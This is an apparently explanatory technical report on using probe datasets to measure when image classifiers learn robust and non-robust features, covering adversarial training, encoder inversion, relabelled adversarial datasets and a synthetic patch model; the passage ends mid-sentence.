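# Measuring feature learning during neural network training with probe datasets

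## What it means for a network to learn a feature

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network gives the right label to most images in a training set. Researchers usually judge the trained network by its test accuracy, the share of new images it labels correctly. Test accuracy does not show which properties of the images the network uses, or when in training it started using them. A network that recognises cats may rely on the shape of the ears or on a pattern in the pixel values that no person would notice, and its accuracy could be the same either way.

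Researchers can tell such cases apart with a probe dataset, a set of labelled inputs built so that only one chosen kind of feature predicts the label. If a network trained on ordinary images labels the probe dataset correctly, it can use features of that kind. Repeating the test during training shows when the network gained this ability. One line of this work grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Researchers in this line sort features by whether such small alterations can stop them from predicting the label.

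### Features, usefulness and robustness

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a real number. Their definitions assume two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled images. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if on average it agrees with the label:

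$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

How furry an image looks is a useful feature for telling cats from aircraft. If a feature is negatively correlated with the label, its negative is useful instead.

A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still agrees with the label after the worst alteration $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted ones:

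$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,m(x,y)\,\big]\ \ge\ \gamma ,\qquad\text{where}\quad m(x,y)=\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta).$$

For images, $\Delta(x)$ usually contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most a small bound $\epsilon$, such as 4/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range. The presence of a human face, for example, is a robust feature because a face remains easy to recognise after changes of that size.

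A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. As an invented example, suppose a colour image has 32 by 32 pixels, and so 3,072 values. In every cat image, a fixed pattern raises half of these values by 2/255 and lowers the rest by 2/255, and aircraft images carry the opposite pattern. If each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 50/255, nobody could see the pattern. But averaging all the values, after flipping the sign of those that the cat pattern lowers, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9/255, and the sign of the average then gives the right class for about 99 images in 100. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can add the opposite pattern at that strength. This shifts the signal in a cat image from $+2/255$ to $-6/255$, so the feature indicates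 the wrong class almost every time. Under the same attack, an ear whose outline differs from the background by 60/255 would keep a contrast of at least 44/255.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, build this contrast into a mathematical model of images, where robust features are strong but occupy few patches and non-robust features are weak but occupy many. The synthetic data in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) follow the same assumption, with an amplitude of 6.0 for robust features and 0.2 for non-robust ones. This assumption is about images and does not follow from the definitions.

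Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the size of the attack and what it targets. A feature that is robust at 4/255 may be non-robust at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues use the worst perturbation for the feature itself, whereas *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the perturbation that most raises the loss of a particular network, and calls a feature non-robust if it then correlates with some other class. The two tests could therefore classify the same feature differently. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case, which they credit to Gabriel Goh, where adding a robust feature to a fragile, uninformative one can give a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although everything predictive in it is robust. They argue that their experiments rule this out as an explanation of their results, because a network trained on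 such features would not generalise.

The formulas define "robust" without reference to people, so a robust feature is not necessarily one a human would look at. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images built to set a given classifier against another, its choices matched an individual participant's at chance level (48.6–51.3% of the time), while the majority choice of the other participants matched that individual's 85.0–86.8% of the time. These images were deliberately selected to be hard. On the same images, 17 other robust models that had played no part in generating them agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3%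 of the time.

Interpretability research often uses "feature" in a different sense from Ilyas and colleagues. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for instance, a feature is a pattern in the input that a particular layer of a network encodes. The paper assumes that the layer encodes it as a direction in its activations (the numbers the layer computes for a given input). A feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues exists whether or not any network encodes it, so one can ask when a network learns it.

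### Adversarial examples and the two kinds of training

For an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, an adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ within a bound $\epsilon$, that a network assigns to a class other than $c^*$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such $\delta$ exists. Nobody can search every possible $\delta$, so researchers run several strong attacks and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but 0% robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

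Standard training fits the weights $\theta$ to unaltered images by minimising the average loss $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)]$, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. This objective rewards any feature that predicts the label and makes no distinction between robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_\theta(x,y)\,\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad W_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y).$$

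In practice, the training program approximates the inner maximum at each update by moving the image one or more steps in the direction that raises the loss and clipping the result to the permitted range. Relying on a non-robust feature now lowers the network's accuracy during training, but this does not remove every such feature. Reznik and colleagues used four robust classifiers to make their images. The strongest, a Swin-L network, correctly classifies 79.7% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under attack at 4/255, so attacks of the size used in its training still disrupt some of the features it relies on. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary data. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, Mouton and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 88.55% after standard training and 76.08% after adversarial training.

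Researchers have not settled whether non-robust features fully account for adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues left room for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, as one cause and possibly the main one. The packed features overlap, so an attack can affect one by disturbing others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to the explanation based on non-robust features. Probe datasets do not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because they require only that both robust and non-robust predictive features exist.

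The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class, and everything before that layer is called the encoder. The encoder's outputs are therefore the features, as defined above, that the classifier combines. Researchers can use the encoder to work with features they could not write down by hand, by altering one image until the encoder represents it like another.

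A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Checkpoints matter because the final weights may not show what happened earlier. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), for example, the shallow layers respond similarly to clean and perturbed images early in training, but the similarity then declines.

### Training on constructed data and testing on it

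Researchers use constructed datasets for two purposes that are easy to confuse, partly because the same images can serve both.

One purpose is to find out what the data contain. The experimenter trains a new network on the constructed images and tests it on real ones. To build such a dataset, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard-trained network assigned it to that class, and stored it with the target class as its label. To a person, the dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. When the target classes were random, networks trained on it classified real, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the real images. When a fixed rule assigned the target class, so that the robust features were consistently paired with the wrong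 label, accuracy was still 43.7%. Mouton and colleagues repeated the random version on five medical image collections and found the same pattern, including 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST (chance 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST (chance 50%).

These results show that useful non-robust features exist in the data and that a network can learn them when little else predicts the label. They do not show how much a network trained on the original images uses these features, because that network had robust features to learn from as well. When two features both predict the label, a network can favour one, as Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?*. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on synthetic pictures where an object's shape and its colour each predicted the label perfectly. Colour could be decoded from the trained network's layers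 almost without error. Shape could be decoded much less accurately, and in some layers less accurately than before training. Yet networks trained to classify by shape alone learned shape readily.

The second purpose of a constructed dataset is to find out what a given network has learned. The network trains only on real images and is tested on the constructed ones at successive checkpoints. Li and Li followed a recipe from Ilyas and colleagues to make one dataset from a standard-trained encoder and another from an adversarially trained one. They tracked the share of each dataset that a network classified correctly as it trained, and called this share feature learning accuracy. It measures the network being tested, unlike the 63.3% above, which describes CIFAR-10. In this report, a probe dataset is a constructed dataset used for this second purpose.

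### Three meanings of "learned"

A probe dataset is also different from a linear probe. A linear probe is a small classifier or predictor, $\varphi(z)=w^\top z+b$, that an experimenter fits to the activations $z$ of one layer while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the fitted probe predicts a property of the input, that property can be decoded from the layer. With a probe dataset, the experimenter fits nothing and uses the outputs of the network's own last layer.

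In the weakest sense, a network has learned a feature if a probe can decode the feature from its activations. Even an untrained network can meet this standard. Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear probes to an AlexNet with random weights and recovered the identity of letters in its input images with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Linear probes can also underestimate what a network has learned. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that later layers are mostly nonlinear and may extract information that a linear readout misses.

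A stronger sense of learning a feature requires the network's output to respond to it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe could predict how much of a task remained ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is perfect prediction). The researchers then shifted the activations so that the probe would indicate 20% more progress. The readings of probes on later layers did not change, and the model's movements did not become those expected later in the task. The experiment therefore did not show that the decodable signal drives the output, though the model may still use progress in some other form, since the test covered only one direction in one layer.

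In the strongest sense, a network has learned a feature only if its output depends on that feature when other features compete with it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict from how much it relies on each cue to recognize ordinary pictures. Pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another test the first, and removing a cue from ordinary pictures tests the second. The results can differ, and reliance is hard to measure fairly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away and 28% when they scrambled local shape, which suggests reliance on shape. Jiang and colleagues object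 that scrambling may destroy more of the information that separates the classes. When they matched the damage using their own index and replaced scrambling with a gentler distortion, all five convolutional networks they tested appeared to rely more on texture.

A probe dataset tests the middle sense, whether the output responds to the feature. If the chosen feature is the only thing in the images that predicts the label, the output of a network that labels them correctly must depend on that feature. The feature must also be decodable from the encoder's outputs, because the last layer is a linear function of them. An untrained network would score near chance even if a linear probe could recover the feature from its layers.

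A network that responds to a feature in isolation may not depend on it when other features compete with it. For example, a network might classify a set of purely robust features well and still rely on non-robust features in ordinary photographs, where both are present. The distinction between response and dependence is less clear when the probe images are made from real photographs of other classes, because each image may keep visible traces of its original class. Those traces do not predict the label across the dataset, but in any single image they can push the network towards a different answer, so the score partly reflects competition as well as response.

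## Building robust and non-robust probe sets from trained encoders

Ilyas and colleagues used trained encoders to build datasets of features that nobody could write down by hand. An adversarially trained network relies mainly on robust features, so its encoder's outputs mainly measure those. Suppose an experimenter changes a photograph of a frog until the encoder's outputs nearly match those for a photograph of a truck, and labels the result "truck". The features that the encoder measures now indicate a truck. The rest of the image still comes from the frog photograph, which the experimenter picked at random, so over many such images it does not predict the label. Repeating the procedure with the encoder of a standard-trained network gives a second dataset.

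Researchers call this process inversion. Inverting an adversarially trained encoder produces a robust probe set, and inverting an encoder trained in the standard way produces a non-robust one.

### The procedure

The construction starts from a labelled dataset $\mathcal{D}$, such as the CIFAR-10 training images.

1. Train a reference network on $\mathcal{D}$, adversarially for a robust probe set or in the standard way for a non-robust one. Keep its encoder $g$ and do not change its weights again.
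2. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ from $\mathcal{D}$ as the target image, and compute its representation $g(x)$, the list of numbers that the encoder outputs for it.
3. Draw a start image $x_0$ from $\mathcal{D}$ at random, without regard to $y$.
4. Change the start image in small steps so that its representation approaches $g(x)$.
5. Store the final image with the target's label $y$, and repeat from step 2 for every image in $\mathcal{D}$.

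Step 4 approximately solves the problem

$$\min_{x'\in[0,1]^d}\ \lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, also written $\ell_2$. The method is gradient descent, which also trains networks, but here it adjusts pixels and leaves the weights alone. Write $D(x')$ for the distance to be reduced. Its gradient $\nabla D(x')$ is the direction in which the distance grows fastest, and each update moves the image by a fixed length $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

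$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(x'-\eta\,\frac{\nabla D(x')}{\lVert\nabla D(x')\rVert_2}\right).$$

Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long, however quickly the distance is changing at that point. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 ensures that the result is always a valid image.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the reference network. They trained the robust version against perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. For the inversion, they used a step length of $\eta=0.1$ and took 1,000 steps when starting from another image, or 10,000 when starting from random noise. The procedure does not limit how far the image may move. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ apart, so 1,000 steps, with a total length of 100, are enough to turn any start image into any other. For Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger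 photographs in nine animal classes, they trained against perturbations of length up to 3 and took 2,000 inversion steps of length 1.

### The condition the dataset should meet

Let $F_C$ be the set of features that the reference network $C$ uses, which are the outputs of its encoder. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the ideal dataset $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f\in F_C,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

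Every feature that the reference network uses would be as useful as it is on real images, and every other feature would be useless.

Inversion works directly on the features in $F_C$. If $g(x')$ is close to $g(x)$, each of these features has nearly the value it had on the target image. The features outside $F_C$ are harder to control, because nobody has a list of them to adjust or check. Starting from a random image is meant to keep them from predicting the label. A frog photograph brings in frog features, but it is as likely to get the label "truck" as any other, so these features do not predict the label over the whole dataset. The random choice of start image has to include the target's own class. Otherwise, a visible frog would rule out the label "frog", and the start image would become slightly predictive.

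This argument assumes that the descent leaves features outside $F_C$ unchanged from the start image. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption, but it cannot hold exactly because different features depend on the same pixels. Leakage is any predictive feature that enters the dataset unintentionally.

The condition is also too strict if taken literally. If two encoder outputs both correlate positively with the label, so does their sum, which is a function of the image but usually not an encoder output. A more workable requirement is that the dataset should contain no information about the label beyond what the encoder's outputs carry.

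The condition does not involve robustness. The name "robust probe set" is therefore accurate only to the extent that the adversarially trained network uses robust features alone. The name "non-robust" is more puzzling, since a standard encoder's outputs should depend on both kinds of feature.

### A two-coordinate example

A made-up example, with two numbers in place of an image, shows why inverting a standard encoder copies mostly non-robust features. The target is $(2,1)$ and the start is $(-1,-1)$. In both coordinates, a positive value indicates the target's class and a negative value the other class. An attacker may move a point by a distance of up to 1.5, which is enough to lower the target's first coordinate only to 0.5 but its second to $-0.5$. The first coordinate therefore acts as a robust feature and the second as a non-robust one. Suppose also that a person can see only the first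 coordinate.

An adversarially trained encoder might depend only on the first coordinate, so that $g_R(x)=x_1$. It represents the target as 2 and the start as $-1$. Descent raises $x_1$ by 3 to close this gap, which gives $(2,-1)$. A person looking at the result would see the target's value, while the invisible coordinate would keep its starting value.

A standard encoder might compute $g_S(x)=x_1+5x_2$. It represents the target as $2+5=7$ and the start as $-1-5=-6$, a gap of 13. Moving $x_2$ by one unit changes this representation five times as much as moving $x_1$ by one unit, so the gradient points along $(1,5)$. Descent follows that direction to the nearest point with the value 7, which is the smallest change that closes the gap:

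$$x'=(-1,-1)+\frac{13}{1^2+5^2}\,(1,5)=(-1,-1)+(0.5,\,2.5)=(-0.5,\,1.5).$$

The representation now equals the target's, since $-0.5+5\times1.5=7$. But $x_1$ has moved only 0.5 of the 3 units to the target's value, and it is still negative. The second coordinate contributed 12.5 of the 13 units of change in the representation and went past the target's value of 1. A person would still see something close to the starting input.

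The standard encoder does depend on the robust coordinate. Raising $x_1$ from $-1$ to 2 would increase its output by 3. But inversion only has to match the encoder's output, and descent does this mostly by changing the coordinate to which the output is most sensitive. The same sensitivity makes the output easy to attack, since a move of length 1.5 against the direction $(1,5)$ lowers it from 7 to about $-0.6$. Adversarial training penalises this sensitivity, so with the encoder it produces, descent can match the target only by changing what a person sees. The non-robust set still carries a little of the robust feature, because the shift of 0.5 in $x_1$ points towards the target's class.

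Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found the same contrast in photographs. They inverted a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet. Images from the standard encoder tended to look almost identical to the start image, while images from the robust encoder resembled the target whichever start image they used. They then limited how far the image could move from its start and measured how close its representation could get to the target's. The representation came close after a short move with the standard encoder, but with the robust encoder it did so only when the limit was much larger than the radius of 3 used in training.

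### Training new networks on the two sets

Ilyas and colleagues tested their datasets by training new networks on them in the standard way and measuring accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images. They also attacked these test images with perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.25 and up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255. The table compares the results with those of the two reference networks.

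| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, real images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, real images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust set started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust set started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
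| Standard, robust set started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

When the inversion starts from images, networks trained on the two sets have similar standard accuracy (87.68% and 85.40%), but only the one trained on the robust set resists attack. Neither network was trained on adversarial perturbations, so the difference must come from the features in the images. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the reference network, so the images probably don't just encode the reference network's weights. The robustness also doesn't seem to come from a weak attack, since accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points when the researchers tried up to 2,500 gradient steps and a second attack objective.

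The robust set transfers only part of the reference network's robustness. At 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy is about 34 points below that of adversarial training. To find where the robustness was lost, Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the new network on other images. Its accuracy under attack was 77.33% on the robust images it had trained on, 62.49% on robust images made from the CIFAR-10 test set, and 48.27% on the real test images. About 15 points of the drop therefore come from moving to unseen images, and about 14 from moving from robust images to real ones.

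Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found a much larger gap. Adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, and standard training on the robust set gave 2.0%. Their attack was also larger. It could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the largest single change), so its $\ell_2$ length could reach 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 in the table. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robust set. Their other results agree with the original ones. The non-robust set gave good standard accuracy but no more robustness than ordinary training, and the robust set gave some standard accuracy and some robustness.

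In the table, accuracy for the non-robust set falls from 87.68% to 45.60% when the images start from noise. The same change hardly affects the robust set, though its robust accuracy at 0.5 rises. The two-coordinate example may explain the difference. A robust encoder forces the image to resemble its target from any start, so the result looks like a photograph even if it began as noise. A standard encoder lets the image stay close to its start, so an image that began as noise still looks like noise. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be low because the network trains on noise-like images and must then classify photographs. They did not test this explanation, and the noise version also used ten times as many steps. The noise-like images may contain the features even if a network can't learn them from those images in a form that works on photographs.

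For a probe set the shift is reversed, because the network trains on photographs and then classifies the constructed images. It could score badly on noise-like images even if it had learned their non-robust features. Starting from photographs avoids this problem, but visible traces of another class then compete with the non-robust features and can also lower the score. Neither starting point gives a pure test of non-robust features.

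Good results from training on a set do not guarantee that it works as a probe either, because the set may combine the features of real images in ways that are unfamiliar to a network trained on real images.

### Relabelled adversarial datasets

To make the mislabelled photographs described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues computed, for each image $x$ and its new class $t$,

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}_C(x',t),$$

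where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the loss of a standard-trained network $C$. On CIFAR-10 they set $\varepsilon=0.5$ and took 100 steps of length 0.1. They call the version with random classes $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{rand}}$ and the version with a fixed rule $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}$. The rule assigned the next class in the list, $t=(y+1)\bmod 10$.

The random version should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{rand}}}[\,t\cdot f(x)\,]\ \begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful and non-robust on } \mathcal{D},\\ \simeq 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

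where $t$ stands for the stored label, written as $\pm1$ as in the earlier definitions. The original object is still visible, but the random draw has broken its link with the label. With the fixed rule, the link is consistent but wrong for real images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}}[\,t\cdot f(x)\,]\ \begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful and non-robust on } \mathcal{D},\\ <0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on } \mathcal{D}.\end{cases}$$

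A network that learns from the visible objects in $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}$ will label every cat as the next class, so it will do worse than chance on the real test set.

On Restricted ImageNet, networks trained on these sets reached 87.9% accuracy with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Training on the real Restricted ImageNet images gave 96.6%. A control experiment supports the view that non-robust features are responsible. When an adversarially trained network replaced $C$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. A small perturbation barely changes the features such a network uses, so it adds little that predicts $t$. In the fixed-rule version of the control, the network trained on the resulting set assigned 65.5% of real test images to the class after the correct one, because it had learned to match the visible objects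 to their wrong labels. With the standard-trained $C$, only 16.2% of the images were assigned to that class.

A relabelled set and an inverted non-robust set look much the same to a person, since both contain ordinary-looking photographs whose labels seem wrong. They differ in how the experimenter makes them:

| | Inverted non-robust set | Relabelled adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimisation matches | the whole representation of one target image | the class $t$ |
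| Limit on the change | none beyond valid pixel values | $\varepsilon$, for example 0.5 in $\ell_2$ |
| Stored label | the label of the target image | the chosen class $t$ |
| Link between visible object and label | none, because the start is random | none with random $t$, misleading with the fixed rule |

If someone uses the sets as probes, the difference means that the same network can get quite different scores on sets that go by the same name. A network's accuracy against the new labels is the rate at which adversarial examples aimed at $C$ also push this second network to the intended class. A network that relied only on robust features would score about 10% on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{rand}}$, because one random label in ten is the true class. On $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}$ it would score close to zero, because the stored label is always wrong for the visible object.

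The confusion over names began in the original paper, where Ilyas and colleagues write $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{NR}$ for the inverted set in the main text and $D_{NR}$ for the relabelled set in the pseudocode. Crawford and colleagues use "non-robust" for the inverted set and for both relabelled ones. Mouton and colleagues call their randomly relabelled medical images a "nonrobust feature dataset". They perturbed only images that the reference network had classified correctly, by at most 4/255 per pixel value. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies "robust" to any constructed dataset whose classifier was adversarially trained, so the name describes how the images were made and doesn't specify what they contain. A reader can usually identify the method from the optimisation. Matching two representations gives an inverted set, and lowering the loss for a chosen class within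 a bound $\varepsilon$ gives a relabelled one.

### Choices to record

Two probe sets made by the same recipe can differ in ways that change the scores, so anyone who publishes a curve should record how they made the set, starting with the encoder. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares robust sets from two adversarially trained networks, one of which had also learned from an auxiliary dataset. New networks trained on the set from the network with auxiliary data were more accurate and more robust than those trained on the other set, so the two sets did not contain equally good features even though both were constructed to be "robust".

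The norm and radius used in adversarial training determine which features count as robust. Ilyas and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and Li and Li used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 with a different architecture, WideResNet-34-10. Neither limit allows every perturbation that the other does, so a feature can be robust under one and not the other. The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows perturbations with a much larger $\ell_2$ norm, but the $\ell_2$ limit allows a single pixel value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows.

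The start image matters most for the non-robust set, as shown by the 42-point difference between starting from an image and starting from noise. The number and length of the steps also matter, because they determine whether the descent finishes. *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, the guide to the software library that Engstrom and colleagues used, gives working code for inversion. The code starts from a grey image with a little noise and takes 10,000 steps of length 1, ten times the step length that Ilyas and colleagues used on the same dataset. The library can also run the descent on an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, which changes the resulting images even if the encoder and target stay the same.

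Step counts do not show how well the inversion worked. For that, one needs the distance that remains at the end, divided by the size of the target's representation so that different encoders are easier to compare:

$$r=\frac{\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert g(x)\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 0 means a perfect match. Robust encoders require moving the images farther, so a fixed number of steps could leave a larger distance in the robust set than in the non-robust one. A network might then score lower on the robust set only because the inversion is less complete. Classifying each set with its own reference network gives a second check. The last layer depends only on the representation, so after a perfect inversion the reference network predicts the same class for each image as for its target. With CIFAR-10 test images as targets, the reference networks in the table should score 90.83% on the robust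 set and 95.25% on the non-robust set. A clearly lower score would point to incomplete inversion.

Ilyas and colleagues had to take their target and start images from the training set because they wanted to train new networks on the result. Training images are a problem for a probe set, because the network under test has already seen them with their labels and may have memorised some of them. The code in the robustness guide avoids this for the targets by taking them from the test set, and the start images should come from there too.

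Li and Li's paper shows how easy it is to omit these details. Their paragraph on experimental settings gives the architecture, the norm and radius of the perturbations, and the number of training iterations for each dataset. It omits the start images, the number of inversion steps, the remaining distance, and whether the targets were training or test images. The caption to their illustration of elephant and cat features mentions starting from random noise, but the settings do not specify whether the measured datasets also started from noise.

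## Testing the measure on synthetic data with known features

The experimenter puts the features into synthetic data and can remove either kind completely, so a probe set can contain only the intended features, which inversion cannot guarantee. Li and Li defined feature learning accuracy on synthetic data, using a network simple enough that one can compare the score with the weights.

### Images made of patches

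In their model, an image $X=(x_1,\dots,x_P)$ consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Each of the $k$ classes has a robust feature $u_j$ and a non-robust feature $v_j$, which are also vectors of $d$ numbers. The inner product $\langle u_j,x_p\rangle$ gives the strength of the feature $u_j$ in the patch $x_p$, so each feature vector defines a function from inputs to numbers, as in the earlier definition. All $2k$ feature vectors have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes, so they are orthogonal.

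To generate an image, the experimenter draws a label $y$ at random, divides the patches into a robust set $\mathcal J_R$ and a non-robust set $\mathcal J_{NR}$, and fills them in:

$$x_p=\begin{cases}\alpha_p u_y+\xi_p & \text{if } p\in\mathcal J_R,\\ \beta_p v_y+\xi_p & \text{if } p\in\mathcal J_{NR}.\end{cases}$$

The strengths $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are positive, and $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ in each coordinate. Li and Li assume that robust features are much stronger ($\alpha_p\gg\beta_{p'}$) but much rarer. For some exponent $\tau\ge 3$, the sum of $\alpha_p^{\tau}$ over the robust patches is far smaller than the sum of $\beta_p^{\tau}$ over the non-robust ones.

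Their example is a picture of a cat, where the ears stand out in a few patches and most other patches contain faint texture that looks like noise to a person. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, which is larger than $\beta_p$ and much smaller than $\alpha_p$. A change of this size can replace a non-robust feature with another class's feature, but can only weaken a robust one.

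The network has $m$ filters $w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,m}$ for each class $i$. It applies every filter to every patch, adds up the results, and predicts the class with the largest output:

$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma\big(\langle w_{i,r},x_p\rangle\big).$$

The activation $\sigma(z)$ is zero for negative $z$, equals $z^q/(q\varrho^{q-1})$ between 0 and a threshold $\varrho$, and is linear above $\varrho$. Li and Li mainly use $q=3$.

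### The formal definition of feature learning accuracy

To build the robust probe set $\mathcal D_R$, take images from the model and replace every $v_y$ with a vector of zeros. Removing every $u_y$ instead gives the non-robust probe set $\mathcal D_{NR}$. The noise and the label stay as they were. For either set $\mathcal D_{\mathcal H}$, the feature learning accuracy of a network $F$ is

$$\Pr_{(X_f,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\mathcal H}}\Big[\arg\max_{i} F_i(X_f)=y\Big].$$

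These probe sets are exact, and the network makes the score easy to interpret. A patch of zeros adds nothing to any output, so without noise the output for a full image is the sum of the outputs for its two probe versions. A feature therefore makes the same contribution to the output in an ordinary image as it does in isolation, which is not true of deep networks in general.

For a single filter, the obvious measure of learning is its correlation with the feature, $\langle w_{i,r},f\rangle$. Li and Li describe feature learning accuracy as a generalisation of this correlation to nonlinear models and features. One can see the connection by working out the output for a noiseless robust probe image. As long as every filter's input is below the threshold,

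$$F_i(X_f)=\frac{\sum_{p\in\mathcal J_R}\alpha_p^{q}}{q\varrho^{q-1}}\ \sum_{r=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\langle w_{i,r},u_y\rangle\big)^{q}.$$

The fraction is the same for every class, so the network predicts the class whose filters correlate most with $u_y$, however small the correlation. Suppose there are two classes with one filter each, and the correct class's filter has a correlation of 0.02 with $u_y$ while the other has 0.01. The network labels every such image correctly, just as it would with correlations of 2 and 1. But if its filters have a correlation of 1 with the non-robust feature, the robust feature contributes almost nothing to its output on ordinary images. A network can therefore score perfectly on a robust probe set while barely using robust features.

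### The two theorems

A network can fit the data using either kind of feature. If each class has a single filter, either $w_{i,1}=\gamma v_i$ or $w_{i,1}=\gamma u_i$, the training loss becomes negligible when $\gamma$ is large, but only the network with the $u_i$ filters withstands attack. The kind of network that results depends on the training procedure.

For standard training from random weights, Li and Li prove that after a number of steps polynomial in $d$, with high probability,

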